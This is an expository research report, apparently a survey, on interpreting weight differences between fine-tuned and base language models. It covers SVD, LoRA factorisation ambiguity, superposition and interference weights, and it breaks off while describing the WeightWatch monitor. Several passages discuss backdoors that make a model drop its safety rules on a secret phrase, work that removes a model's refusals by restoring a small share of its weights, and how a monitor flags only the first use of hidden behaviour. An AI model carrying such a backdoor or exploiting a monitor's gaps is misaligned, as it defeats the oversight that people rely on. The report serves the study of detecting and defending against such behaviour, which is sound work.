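# Interpretability of weight differences between fine-tuned and base models

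## What a weight difference is and what it would mean to understand it

Fine-tuning is a further, narrower round of training for a language model that already works. The first round runs over a huge body of general text. The later one might use chat transcripts, worked mathematics problems or examples of requests to turn down. Both rounds change the same thing, the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. Fine-tuning leaves the shapes of those matrices alone, so anyone who has the model from before (the base model) and the model from after (the fine-tuned model) can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. What remains is the weight difference, written ΔW:

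ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

Adding every ΔW to the base weights reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, so together the differences contain everything the extra training changed. But they consist of millions or billions of small, unlabelled numbers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call such differences "not generally interpretable". The researchers whose work this report covers try to split ΔW into parts that a person can understand.

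### Why anyone would read it

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of the open model Llama-2 7B available for download in July 2025. Outsiders often can't read the training data to find out what fine-tuning did, because developers who release weights frequently keep the full data private. Even a public dataset may be too large to work with directly, as Goel and colleagues point out.

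Another option is to run the model and observe its behaviour, but this only works on inputs that trigger the behaviour in question. The standard worry is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to drop its safety rules when a secret phrase appears. A tester who doesn't have the phrase sees a normal model. Tools based on a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) also work poorly on anything rare. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a benchmark called AxBench, in which one such tool was used to detect concepts in text. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when the share of examples containing the concept dropped from half to 1%. In contrast, the weight changes that make a backdoor work are in ΔW whether or not anyone finds the phrase.

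Researchers also hope that a change is easier to understand than a whole model. Chris Olah and his colleagues on OpenAI's Clarity team were talking about "model diffing" by 2018, a name taken from the diff tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) as systematically comparing models to find what differs at the level of concepts, for example to follow a model through its training. Olah replied under the post that the account was pretty accurate and credited a wider circle of researchers with the thinking. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) still uses the software analogy, arguing that no programmer would audit a million lines to approve an update that changed only 50 of them.

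Comparing a weight difference to a code diff makes the problem seem a bit easier than it is. A reviewer can read code and point to the lines that changed. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) describes the differences in fully fine-tuned reasoning models as many and diffuse. So before anyone can review the changes to a model, someone has to work out what units to divide them into.

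### One layer, in numbers

Most of the weights in a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a vector x, which represents the model's state at one token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplies it by a matrix W. Here is a toy layer with three inputs and three outputs, before and after fine-tuning:

```
 W_base       W_fine-tuned      ΔW

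 2  1  0        2  1  1       0  0  1
 1  0  3        4  3  3       3  3  0
 0  2  1        3  5  1       3  3  0
```

For the input x = (1, 1, 0), the base layer outputs (3, 1, 2) and the fine-tuned layer outputs (3, 7, 8). The change is (0, 6, 6), which equals ΔW·x. This holds for any input, because W_fine-tuned·x − W_base·x = ΔW·x. For x = (1, −1, 0), both layers output (1, 1, −2). This shows that a weight difference can change a layer's output for some input directions and not for others.

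In a full network the earlier layers have changed too. By the time the same text reaches this layer, the fine-tuned model feeds it some x′ where the base model feeds it x, and the gap between the two outputs has two pieces:

W_fine-tuned·x′ − W_base·x = ΔW·x′ + W_base·(x′ − x)

An activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's on the same text. At a given layer, it combines the effect of that layer's own weight change, ΔW, with the effect of changes in earlier layers, which passes through the layer's old weights. The activation difference also varies with the text, while ΔW is fixed. Much of the work on model diffing compares activations, and it is easy to confuse with the work on weights.

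The block of threes in ΔW sums the first two inputs and adds three times that sum to both the second and third outputs. It detects one direction in the input, (1, 1, 0), and adds one direction to the output, (0, 1, 1). A piece of a matrix that works like this is called a rank-one component, the input direction is its read direction, and the output direction is its write direction. The lone 1 in the corner is another rank-one component, which reads the third input and writes to the first output. The toy ΔW is the sum of these two components.

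For each token, a rank-one component can be summarized by a single number, which measures how far the input points along the read direction. This is useful in practice because researchers already have tools for finding which inputs change such a number.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds rank-one components in any matrix. It writes

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

where each vᵢ is a read direction of length one, each uᵢ is a write direction of length one, and the singular value σᵢ gives the component's strength. The vᵢ are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The list runs from the largest σ to the smallest. In the toy example σ₁ = 6, with v₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and u₁ = (0, 1, 1)/√2, while σ₂ = 1, with v₂ = (0, 0, 1) and u₂ = (1, 0, 0). If someone keeps only the first k components, the result is the closest matrix to ΔW that k rank-one components can make. Here the first component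 alone accounts for 36/37 of the sum of squared entries, or about 97%. That is a fact about the size of numbers. Nothing in the mathematics says that large components mean more than small ones, or that perpendicular directions are the meaningful ones.

Some weight differences are small by construction. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the old matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it in the form of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, and the rank r is far below both d and k. The layer computes

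h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx

where α is a constant that sets the scale. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at the first step the adapted model is identical to the base model. With r = 1, A is a single read direction and B a single write direction. In the toy example A = (1, 1, 0) and B = (0, 3, 3)ᵀ would reproduce the block of threes, and there would be no room left for the lone 1. At real sizes the saving is enormous. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, and a rank-one adapter for it has 24,576.

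Hu and colleagues wanted to save memory, and they were surprised by how low the rank could be. When they adapted two kinds of attention matrix throughout GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank one and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such a low rank to be enough for every task. Teaching a model a new language, for instance, could well need a much higher one. LoRA appeals to interpretability researchers for a different reason. A LoRA adapter is a weight difference that they can force to have few parts, instead of hoping to find few parts afterwards.

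In an early look at what ΔW does, Hu and colleagues examined one attention matrix from the 48th of GPT-3's 96 layers. Measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries, the base matrix had size 61.95 and a rank-four difference had size 6.91, about a ninth as much. The part of the base matrix that lay along ΔW's input and output directions had size 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the base matrix's own strongest directions. Fine-tuning had therefore amplified directions that the base model already used a little, by a factor of about 21.5 (6.91 divided by 0.32). Hu and colleagues suggest that adaptation amplifies features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise. The result is suggestive, but it rests on lengths and angles, which don't show what any of those directions represents.

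In 2022, researchers found a hint that singular directions might be meaningful, though in ordinary weights rather than weight differences. They took the SVD of weight matrices in GPT-2 models and translated each singular vector into tokens, using the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word predictions. Many of the resulting word lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head, one direction gave words for writing, another gave words for recordings, and a third gave words for social media. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the researchers judged roughly 70–80% of the top 50 directions to be highly interpretable, while random matrices gave no themes. They also thought, after a more casual look, that most individual neurons had no clear theme. These were judgements by eye, directions in early layers were much less interpretable, and some directions mixed several themes.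 Still, the results gave a reason to try SVD on weight differences.

### Neurons, features and the question

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer in a transformer's MLP block. This block is the part of each layer that maps a token's vector into a larger space, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, and maps the result back to the original size. Applying the function this way distinguishes the coordinates from other directions in the space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "privileged basis" and says it makes the things the model represents somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

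Those things are features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean", usually as a direction in its activations. Elhage and colleagues find features hard to define satisfactorily. They consider "any function of the input" too broad, and "any property a human understands" too narrow because it excludes properties that a model represents but people don't understand. They tentatively favor defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

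A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, causing some interference between them.

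The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset and fᵢ(x) is the strength of entry i, also called a latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the entries, so most of them are zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to turn 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. An annotator then scored a sample of both without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant the annotator couldn't even form a guess.

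That result came from a single-layer model, so it doesn't settle how hard neurons are to interpret in general. But neurons are the natural baseline for a new kind of part, because every transformer has them, finding them takes no extra training, and many researchers work with them despite this difficulty. We should therefore ask whether the parts of ΔW are any easier to interpret than neurons.

### What would count as clear

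People can use a weight difference without examining its contents or understanding it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treats the whole difference as one "task vector" that can be moved between models of the same architecture. Adding two task vectors to a base model gives a model that is good at both tasks, and subtracting one makes the model worse at that task.

Goel and colleagues define understanding a weight difference as being able to correctly answer, in plain language, any question about how the two models differ. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can test methods against it, by building a pair of models with a known difference and checking whether a method reports it. But a method can answer correctly without breaking ΔW into parts.

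Bricken and colleagues set out three standards for features of activations, which carry over with little change to methods that break a weight difference into parts. First, we should be able to describe when a part is active. Second, we should know how the part affects the model's behaviour, and that effect should fit the description. Third, the parts together should explain a good share of the whole.

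Researchers mostly use a language model to describe the parts of a weight difference, because there are far too many to inspect by hand. This is called automated interpretation. Ward and colleagues, who trained rank-one adapters to make a chat model reason at length, ran each unit over the training text and collected the 64 passages where it was most active. They gave these to GPT-5-mini, with the active tokens and their strengths marked, and asked for an explanation of at most ten words and a grade. A grade of 0 means the pattern is specific and every example fits it, 1 means it is broad or noisy but every example still fits, and 2 means the unit looks polysemantic. They used the same prompt for adapter directions, neurons and SAE latents, so the grades are comparable.

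The grades are easy to overinterpret because the same model writes and grades each explanation, and because a unit's strongest activations make it look most coherent. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic until someone checks their weaker activations. In their stricter test, a model explains a unit from passages sampled across the whole range of activation strengths, then uses only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on new text. Ward and colleagues themselves suspect that automated descriptions often miss a unit's true role.

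A part can activate on a topic without affecting what the model writes. Testing whether it has a causal effect requires intervening, either by ablation (setting the part to zero) or by steering (turning it up or down while the model writes). The effect may appear in only one direction. Anthropic describes a feature in a Llama model that makes the model assert American superiority when amplified but has no notable effect when suppressed. Ward and colleagues got inconclusive results from steering with their adapter directions. They often had to amplify a direction to more than 50 times its normal strength before anything visible happened, and the model then tended to backtrack, repeatedly writing "Wait". So a direction with a clear description may still lack a demonstrated effect that matches it.

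**Coverage.** Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which kept 79% of the MLP layer's benefit to prediction. They advise caution about this figure because the remainder may need a long tail of further features. The equivalent test for a weight difference is to replace ΔW with the parts found in it and measure how much of the fine-tuned behaviour remains. The full set of SVD components passes this test perfectly because they sum to ΔW by definition, even if none of them can be interpreted. Conversely, a few easily interpreted directions may account for almost nothing that the fine-tuning did.

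## Why a weight difference does not come in ready-made parts

An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank eight has eight units, each with a row of A that reads from the input and a column of B that writes to the output. The division of ΔW into these units is arbitrary, even without superposition, so we can't interpret ΔW simply by finding what each unit responds to.

### An adapter's units are interchangeable with others

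Take any invertible r × r matrix M. Then

BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

An adapter built from BM⁻¹ and MA has the same ΔW as the original. It gives the same output on every input, so the training loss is the same and gives no basis for choosing between them. But its units are different, and the toy ΔW from the previous section, with its block of threes and lone 1, shows how different they can be. Here are two ways to write it with two units, versions A and B, where the matrix M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns version A into version B.

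```
 Version A   unit 1: reads (1, 1, 0), writes (0, 3, 3)
             unit 2: reads (0, 0, 1), writes (1, 0, 0)

 Version B   unit 1: reads (1, 1, 1), writes (0, 3, 3)
             unit 2: reads (0, 0, 1), writes (1, −3, −3)
```

Suppose the first two inputs are active on French text and the third on computer code. In version A, unit 1 responds only to French. In version B, it also responds to code, and unit 2 subtracts that extra response. Someone who only had version B would report that unit 1 is polysemantic, although the layer computes the same function in both versions.

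*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the interpretation of raw LoRA units "ill-posed". *GPart* (2026) gives the general rule that if a quantity calculated from B and A changes with the choice of M, it is a property of how the adapter is written down and not of the adapter itself. The list of texts that most activate unit 3 and a ranking of the units by importance both change with M in this way.

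This also causes trouble in practice. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a test on six trained LoRA adapters for two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Rescaling the units changed no predictions and moved the models' raw output scores by at most about 0.00002. But the evidence about which units mattered was unstable for both models, and the set of units that a compression method would prune also changed. In a related test that mixed the units with one another, the gradients on individual units changed by a median factor of 2.76, although the units still multiplied out to the same weights.

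At rank one, M is a single non-zero number, so we can only rescale the read and write directions in opposite ways (for example, doubling one and halving the other) or flip the sign of both. Neither changes which inputs the unit responds to, which is a large part of why rank-one adapters appeal to interpretability researchers. But Masiak and colleagues point out that a well-defined unit can still be hard to interpret. A single direction has to represent everything the fine-tune changes, which in their view makes its activations polysemantic "by construction". That seems a little strong to me if the fine-tune only teaches one thing, but most fine-tunes teach several.

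Some training methods remove the freedom to mix units. TopKLoRA, the design Masiak and colleagues propose, adds a non-linear step that lets only a few units act on each token, so the units can no longer be mixed freely. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes a training method that learns a relevance score for each unit. On two adapters for text classification, adding units in order of that score rebuilt ΔW much faster than adding them in random order, and came close to the best possible result, which the SVD gives. This is good evidence that the units have a stable ranking, but the test measures only how much of ΔW's size each unit accounts for, not what the units respond to.

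Taking the SVD of ΔW after training removes the freedom in how ΔW is factorised. The SVD is computed from ΔW itself, so every factorisation of the same ΔW gives the same result. It selects one set of components by requiring the read directions to be perpendicular to each other, and the write directions likewise. If the singular values are all different, these components are unique except for their signs. If two singular values are equal, rotating their read directions within the plane they span, and rotating the write directions to match, gives an equally valid SVD. Exact ties are very rare in trained matrices, but near ties do occur, and they matter once features overlap.

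### What the SVD does to two overlapping features

Suppose a fine-tune taught a layer exactly two things:

ΔW = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ

The layer now detects French text along b₁ and writes a₁, which makes the reply more formal. It also detects medical questions along b₂ and writes a₂, which adds a warning. Let all four directions have length one, and let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular. Both write directions make the model more careful, so let the angle between a₁ and a₂ be 60°.

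The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW. In terms of b₁ and b₂, that matrix is

```
 1.0   0.5
 0.5   1.0
```

where 0.5 is the cosine of 60°. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the singular values are about 1.22 and 0.71. The read directions are (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2. Each component therefore reads both features equally strongly. A researcher who collected the texts that most activate the top component would find French novels and questions about chest pain, and would probably call it polysemantic. The other component goes up on French and down on medicine. Yet the fine-tune consisted of two perfectly clean parts. The SVD couldn't return them because its write directions have to be perpendicular, and a₁ and a₂ are not.

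Singular value decomposition separates the two changes much better when one dominates. If the French part is three times as strong as the medical part, the singular values are about 3.05 and 0.85. The top read direction is about (0.98, 0.18), almost pure French, and the top write direction is within 3° of a₁. The second component's read direction is nearly pure medicine, but its write direction is about 33° away from a₂ because it has to be perpendicular to the top one. A description based on what activates this component would therefore be roughly right, but steering with it would do something other than what the model learned in fine-tuning.

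An angle of 60° is a lot of overlap, and two random directions in a large model are much closer to perpendicular. To show whether less overlap removes the problem, the table gives the angle by which the top read direction tilts away from the stronger feature, both in the 60° case and for write directions whose cosine is only 1/64.

| Strength of the stronger part relative to the weaker | Tilt at 60° | Tilt at a cosine of 1/64 |
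|---|---|---|
| 1 (a tie) | 45° | 45° |
| 1.01 | 44° | 29° |
| 1.1 | 40° | 5° |
| 3 | 10° | 0.3° |

When two features are equally strong, even a tiny overlap makes the SVD mix them as much as possible, which is a tilt of 45°. A clear gap between a feature's strength and the strengths of the others protects it from this mixing. We should therefore trust the SVD most for a few large changes of different sizes, and least in the long tail of a weight difference, where many components have similar singular values.

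Some theory and evidence suggest that a matrix's singular vectors can match features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the matrix that determines which tokens an attention head attends to. They added one head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and trained it to attend whenever a particular feature was present in one token and a partner feature in another. The trained matrix had a single large singular value, and its singular vectors pointed along those two features. When they stored 100 features in 50 dimensions and gave the head 20 pairs to detect, each with a different target strength, every pair ended up with its own singular vectors. In a smaller run, once the head had learned its most important pair, the next feature shifted until it was perpendicular to the first.

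Features may not adjust to the head this way during fine-tuning, because pretraining has already laid them out. Franco and colleagues also tried freezing the features and training only the head, with the features skewed by up to about as much as they had measured in GPT-2. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which they consider good, but a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41°, close to the worst case in the table. They also found some evidence that when a head has more features to detect than it has dimensions, the least important features share a pair of singular vectors.

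In real models they couldn't check against known features, so they tested a consequence. If singular vectors match features, a head's attention to a given token should come from just a few singular components. In Pythia-160M, on prompts where the model has to fill in the right name, one to four components were typically enough for the heads they examined. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors, so it isn't just a result of a few singular values being large. The biggest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. These results concern whole attention matrices, not weight differences, but they show that perpendicular directions can be the meaningful ones.

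Results from a biological model are more discouraging. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares SAEs with SVD as ways of splitting the activations of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Of 82,525 SAE latents across 18 layers, only 189 lay close to one of the top 50 singular directions of their layer. The count was likely to be small because each layer had about 4,600 latents and only 50 directions to match them against. But biological databases had labels for 52.5% of the latents that matched no singular direction and only 14.3% of those that did, so the directions SVD found were, if anything, the less meaningful ones.

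### Interference when many features are active

So far the mixing came from the method, because a better choice of components would have separated French from medicine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, neurons are polysemantic only because the features, though perpendicular to each other, are rotated away from the neuron axes, so the right rotation gives every feature its own unit. In the second, superposition, the feature directions themselves overlap, and no rotation can fix that. The freedom to choose M is a fixable problem like the first, at least in principle.

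Overlap is hard to avoid at real model sizes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers and has to use them to score a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

Consider a read direction that matches feature i perfectly. If h is the layer's input, fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, then the reading is

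fᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. As *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes, the typical overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it is about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 unrelated features are active at strength one, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves noise of about √100/64 ≈ 0.16. The signal from the right feature, when it is present at the same strength, is 1.

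Noise of this size matters little for a strong feature, but it matters more for a weak or rare one because researchers usually work out what a component responds to from its highest readings. Suppose someone runs the component over a million tokens and keeps the top 64. Noise alone would push about 64 tokens above 0.6. A feature that is usually active at 0.5 would then be mostly missing from the list, and the component would seem to respond to unrelated tokens even though its read direction is exactly right.

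Models can use a nonlinear readout to reduce interference between features, but a rank-one component reads linearly. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in a single dimension. If both are active only rarely, a readout that sets negative values to zero can recover almost all the variation in each of them, whereas a linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained. Layers after a rank-one component can still reduce the interference, but a researcher who looks only at the component's own activations won't see that correction.

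The calculation also assumes that directions are random, and real ones probably aren't. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a model in which features for the moves of a hand game interfere with one another, as do features for the sides of a coin, but the two groups are perpendicular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a model can arrange features that tend to occur together so that their overlap reinforces the signal. An imperfect component may therefore respond to a family of related things more often than to an arbitrary mixture. That would make it easier to describe, though the description might not be any more likely to be correct.

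### What subtraction cancels and what the update adds

A weight difference appears to have one advantage over ordinary weights. If most interference was already in the base model, subtracting the base weights should remove it.

The connection a layer W makes from an input feature with direction f to an output feature with direction g has strength g·(Wf). Subtracting the base layer's strength from the fine-tuned layer's gives g·(ΔWf), so any accidental connection that fine-tuning left unchanged cancels exactly. This requires the features to keep their directions. If they have moved, the old weights connect them differently, and part of the old interference no longer cancels.

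The update also adds interference of its own. If fine-tuning adds one clean connection, abᵀ, to a layer with 100,000 input features and 100,000 output features, all pointing in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, every other input feature overlaps slightly with b and every other output feature overlaps slightly with a. The addition therefore changes all ten billion connections. The unintended changes are nearly all around 1/4,096 the size of the intended one, but there are so many that their squares add up to more than 600 times its square. Few of them matter on any given text, because few features are active at once.

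How much harm they do depends on what other inputs look like. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) works this out exactly for a simplified case, in which the features are frozen and training changes only a linear layer on top. If Δ is the update from learning a new task, the damage to an old task A is

½ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

where Σ_A records which feature directions are active on the old task, and how strongly. An update along directions that the old task never uses does no damage. An update along busy directions does a lot, even if the new task has nothing to do with the old one. Two other studies from 2026, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* and *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, likewise trace forgetting to features that compete for the same space.

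### Interference weights

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections "interference weights" and argue that they may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's weights as a whole. They say that even if researchers had a perfect list of features, many of the connections between those features would be noise. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

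Olah and colleagues began with a toy model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and tries to reproduce each feature at its output. The model only needs connections from each feature to itself. The others, called interference weights, are side effects of fitting so many features into so few dimensions. Removing a connection and measuring whether the model gets worse shows which kind it is. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the needed connections were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

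In that model the real connections are also the large ones, so a size threshold would separate them well enough from the spurious ones. This doesn't seem to hold in real models. Olah and colleagues point to a feature for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) in the one-layer language model studied by Bricken and colleagues. The feature's real and spurious connections overlap in size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built a harder toy model, which represents 128 features in 16 dimensions and has to compute connections of varying strength between 0 and 1.

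A threshold fails there because random directions in 16 dimensions overlap by about 0.25, and about a quarter of the connections that the model was supposed to learn are weaker than that. A threshold high enough to exclude these chance overlaps also removes weak connections that the model needs. Cleaning up a weight difference by dropping its small entries or weak connections has the same problem.

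Testing each connection by removing it would avoid the problem, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic already trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, which makes for at least a hundred trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore compared scores that take less computation, such as how often a connection has any effect and how large its effect is on average. These scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit to the model they captured than by how many of the real connections they found. The connections they missed were mostly ones that don't matter very much.

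Comparing two random starts probably works less well for fine-tuning than for the toy models. Each copy of a toy model arranges its features differently, so each has different accidental connections. Two fine-tunes of the same base model start from the same arrangement, so if both learn the same connection, they will tend to produce the same accidental ones too. Agreement between them would then not show that a connection is real.

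Olah and colleagues raise another doubt about every method that treats weights as a sum of parts. Suppose a model must double two features and stores both in one dimension, as opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles them both. If each feature gets its own part, each part needs a weight of 2, so the parts add up to 4 instead of 2. Olah and colleagues suspect that shared weights may sometimes behave more like the maximum of their parts than the sum. If so, the starting assumption of the French and medicine example, that ΔW is the sum of one piece per feature, would be wrong for some fine-tunes.

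Discarding interference weights may not be desirable, because they are part of the model and one hypothesis holds that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter less for alignment, since they are of no use to the model, but say that this needs serious scrutiny.

### A theory that blames interference for lost abilities

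Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* that feature interference is the cause. Pretraining text is so varied that any two features are rarely active together, so a small overlap between them does little harm and the model settles on nearly perpendicular directions. But in narrow training data, the same group of features is active on almost every example, and the harm from their interference grows with the square of the group's size.

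The model can reduce this penalty by pushing the features apart or by merging them. Chen and colleagues argue that merging is the better option when directions are scarce, because it frees one up. Two features fₐ and f_b then become a single feature along (fₐ + f_b)/√2. This is nearly harmless on the fine-tuning data, where the two always appear together. But when a general text contains only fₐ, the merged feature turns it into (fₐ + f_b)/2. This adds half a unit of f_b that the text did not contain, and as the error passes through later layers, it can make the model rank a wrong token above the right one.

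This theory would make weight differences harder to interpret. In the two-feature example, the mixed direction (b₁ + b₂)/√2 was an artefact of the SVD, but under this theory training itself also produces such mixtures. Someone who found one in ΔW could not tell from the weights alone whether the model treats the two features as one or the decomposition method mixed them.

Chen and colleagues also claim that most of the update is cross-talk, based on a count of changes. The number of changes needed to teach a task grows with the number of features the task uses. The number of changes that deal with interference is vastly larger, because it grows with the number of task features multiplied by the number of all other features. The derivation relies on an idealised model with exactly one row of weights per feature, so that changing a row changes one feature. It also counts changes without accounting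 for how much each one matters, so it doesn't show that most of ΔW's effect is cross-talk.

Their experiments support the proposed fix better than the explanation of the problem. They designed a training penalty that discourages wrong tokens from gaining on the right one, and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they counted the cases in general text where a wrong token had newly overtaken the right one. The count was 2.32 million with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.55 million with the penalty. Average accuracy on 44 general benchmarks rose from 66.8% to 68.3%, and accuracy on the mathematics problems also rose. But these are measurements of the model's outputs, which the penalty targets directly, and nobody observed two features merging.

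One comparison by Chen and colleagues fits poorly with the claim about cross-talk. A method called DARE deletes most of the weight changes at random and scales up the rest. If most changes were harmful cross-talk, we might expect this to restore some general ability. Yet in 41 of the 42 combinations of model and task that they report, general accuracy was lower with DARE than with ordinary fine-tuning. They explain that random deletion adds noise and removes useful changes along with harmful ones. That is plausible, but it means the success of pruning can't count as evidence for the theory either.

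### A narrow fine-tune may change little

How much this matters depends on how many features a fine-tune changes. If it changes five, with clearly different strengths, the SVD should recover their directions to within a few degrees in 4,096 dimensions. Other active features would still add noise to the readings, but the directions would be right. Hu and colleagues found that rank-one adapters were enough to teach GPT-3 to write database queries, which suggests that a fine-tune may change only a few features, though one direction can serve several.

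In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied a much broader round of training. They used reinforcement learning to rank the individual weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, looking for those to restore to their base values to stop the model from refusing requests. Restoring 1% of the weights was enough to remove refusals while keeping the model's other abilities.

That is encouraging, but 1% of this model is still about 80 million weights, and they aren't sorted into directions that anyone could describe. It also takes less to break a behaviour than to produce it. Masiak and colleagues found that the set of units they had to remove to disable a backdoor was much smaller than the set that could run it alone. So the result shows that refusals depend on a small share of the weight changes, but it doesn't show how many features are involved.

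### Structure that spans several matrices

The discussion so far has treated one matrix at a time, but fine-tuning changes many, and the output of one part of the model becomes input to parts in later layers. The meaningful unit may be a coordinated change across matrices, which would not be recognizable in any one of them.

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, makes this claim about small transformers (315,000 to 2.2 million weights) trained from scratch on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. Xu subtracted the initial weights from the final ones and tried to rebuild the trained model from a compressed version of the difference. Keeping the top 50 singular components of each matrix preserved about 88% of the sum of squared entries, but accuracy was no better than guessing. With 64 components, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, depending mostly on weight decay, a setting that steadily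 shrinks weights during training. A joint SVD of all the matrices, stacked together, did no better, with 1% to 11% accuracy at half the full rank.

Using the history of training did work. Xu saved the weights at many points during training, treated each saved model as one long list of numbers, and found the main directions in which the whole list had moved. Five such directions recovered 93% to 99% of the final accuracy. Xu calls this "holographic" encoding and concludes that the learned algorithm lies in correlations between matrices, so no decomposition of the final weights alone can find it.

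The SVD's failure here shows that a component's size can be a poor guide to its function. The success of the five directions taken from the training history is less surprising than it looks, because each has as many entries as the model has weights, and they come from a path that ends at the final weights. A straight line from the initial weights to the final ones would rebuild the model perfectly with a single direction, but would explain nothing. The five directions also did not separate the tasks, since removing any one of the first three ruined all three kinds of arithmetic.

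The result also may not carry over to fine-tuning, because these models started from random weights, which weight decay gradually erases. The difference between final and initial weights therefore contains the random starting matrix with its sign reversed, which has full rank and no structure. Dropping the smaller components of the difference leaves some of that noise in the rebuilt model. This would explain why Xu found that stronger weight decay made the matrices harder to compress. A fine-tune starts from weights that already work, so it has no such noise to erase. Xu also acknowledges that larger models trained on language may behave differently.

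## Singular directions of the difference and what they respond to

The SVD should work best on a fine-tune that makes a few changes of clearly different sizes. Planting a backdoor and making a model forget one topic are about the closest real examples, and Zhong and Raghunathan tested singular directions on both. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the unmodified singular directions to monitor a model while it runs.

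### From a weight difference to a monitor

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, through the last matrix of its attention block (the attention output matrix) and the last matrix of its MLP block (the down-projection). For each of these matrices in every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, take the SVD of the difference and keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values. This gives 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 write directions for a model with 32 layers.

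They then run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. At each token they compute the cosine between the residual stream after a layer and each of that layer's 40 directions, and record the lowest and highest values seen so far. The monitor flags a new text if the cosine for any direction, at any token, falls outside its range by more than 0.01. The range then widens to include the new value, so the monitor is built to catch the first use of a hidden behaviour and may well miss the second. They keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, and skip the last three layers for numerical stability.

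The cosine measures how closely the residual stream aligns with a write direction. Measuring how strongly the component's read direction responds would require looking at the values inside the block. The two should often go together, but other parts of the model can write along the same direction and raise the cosine even when the changed component contributes nothing. A text with an extreme cosine therefore shows when a direction is present in the model's state, which is slightly different from what the weight change responds to.

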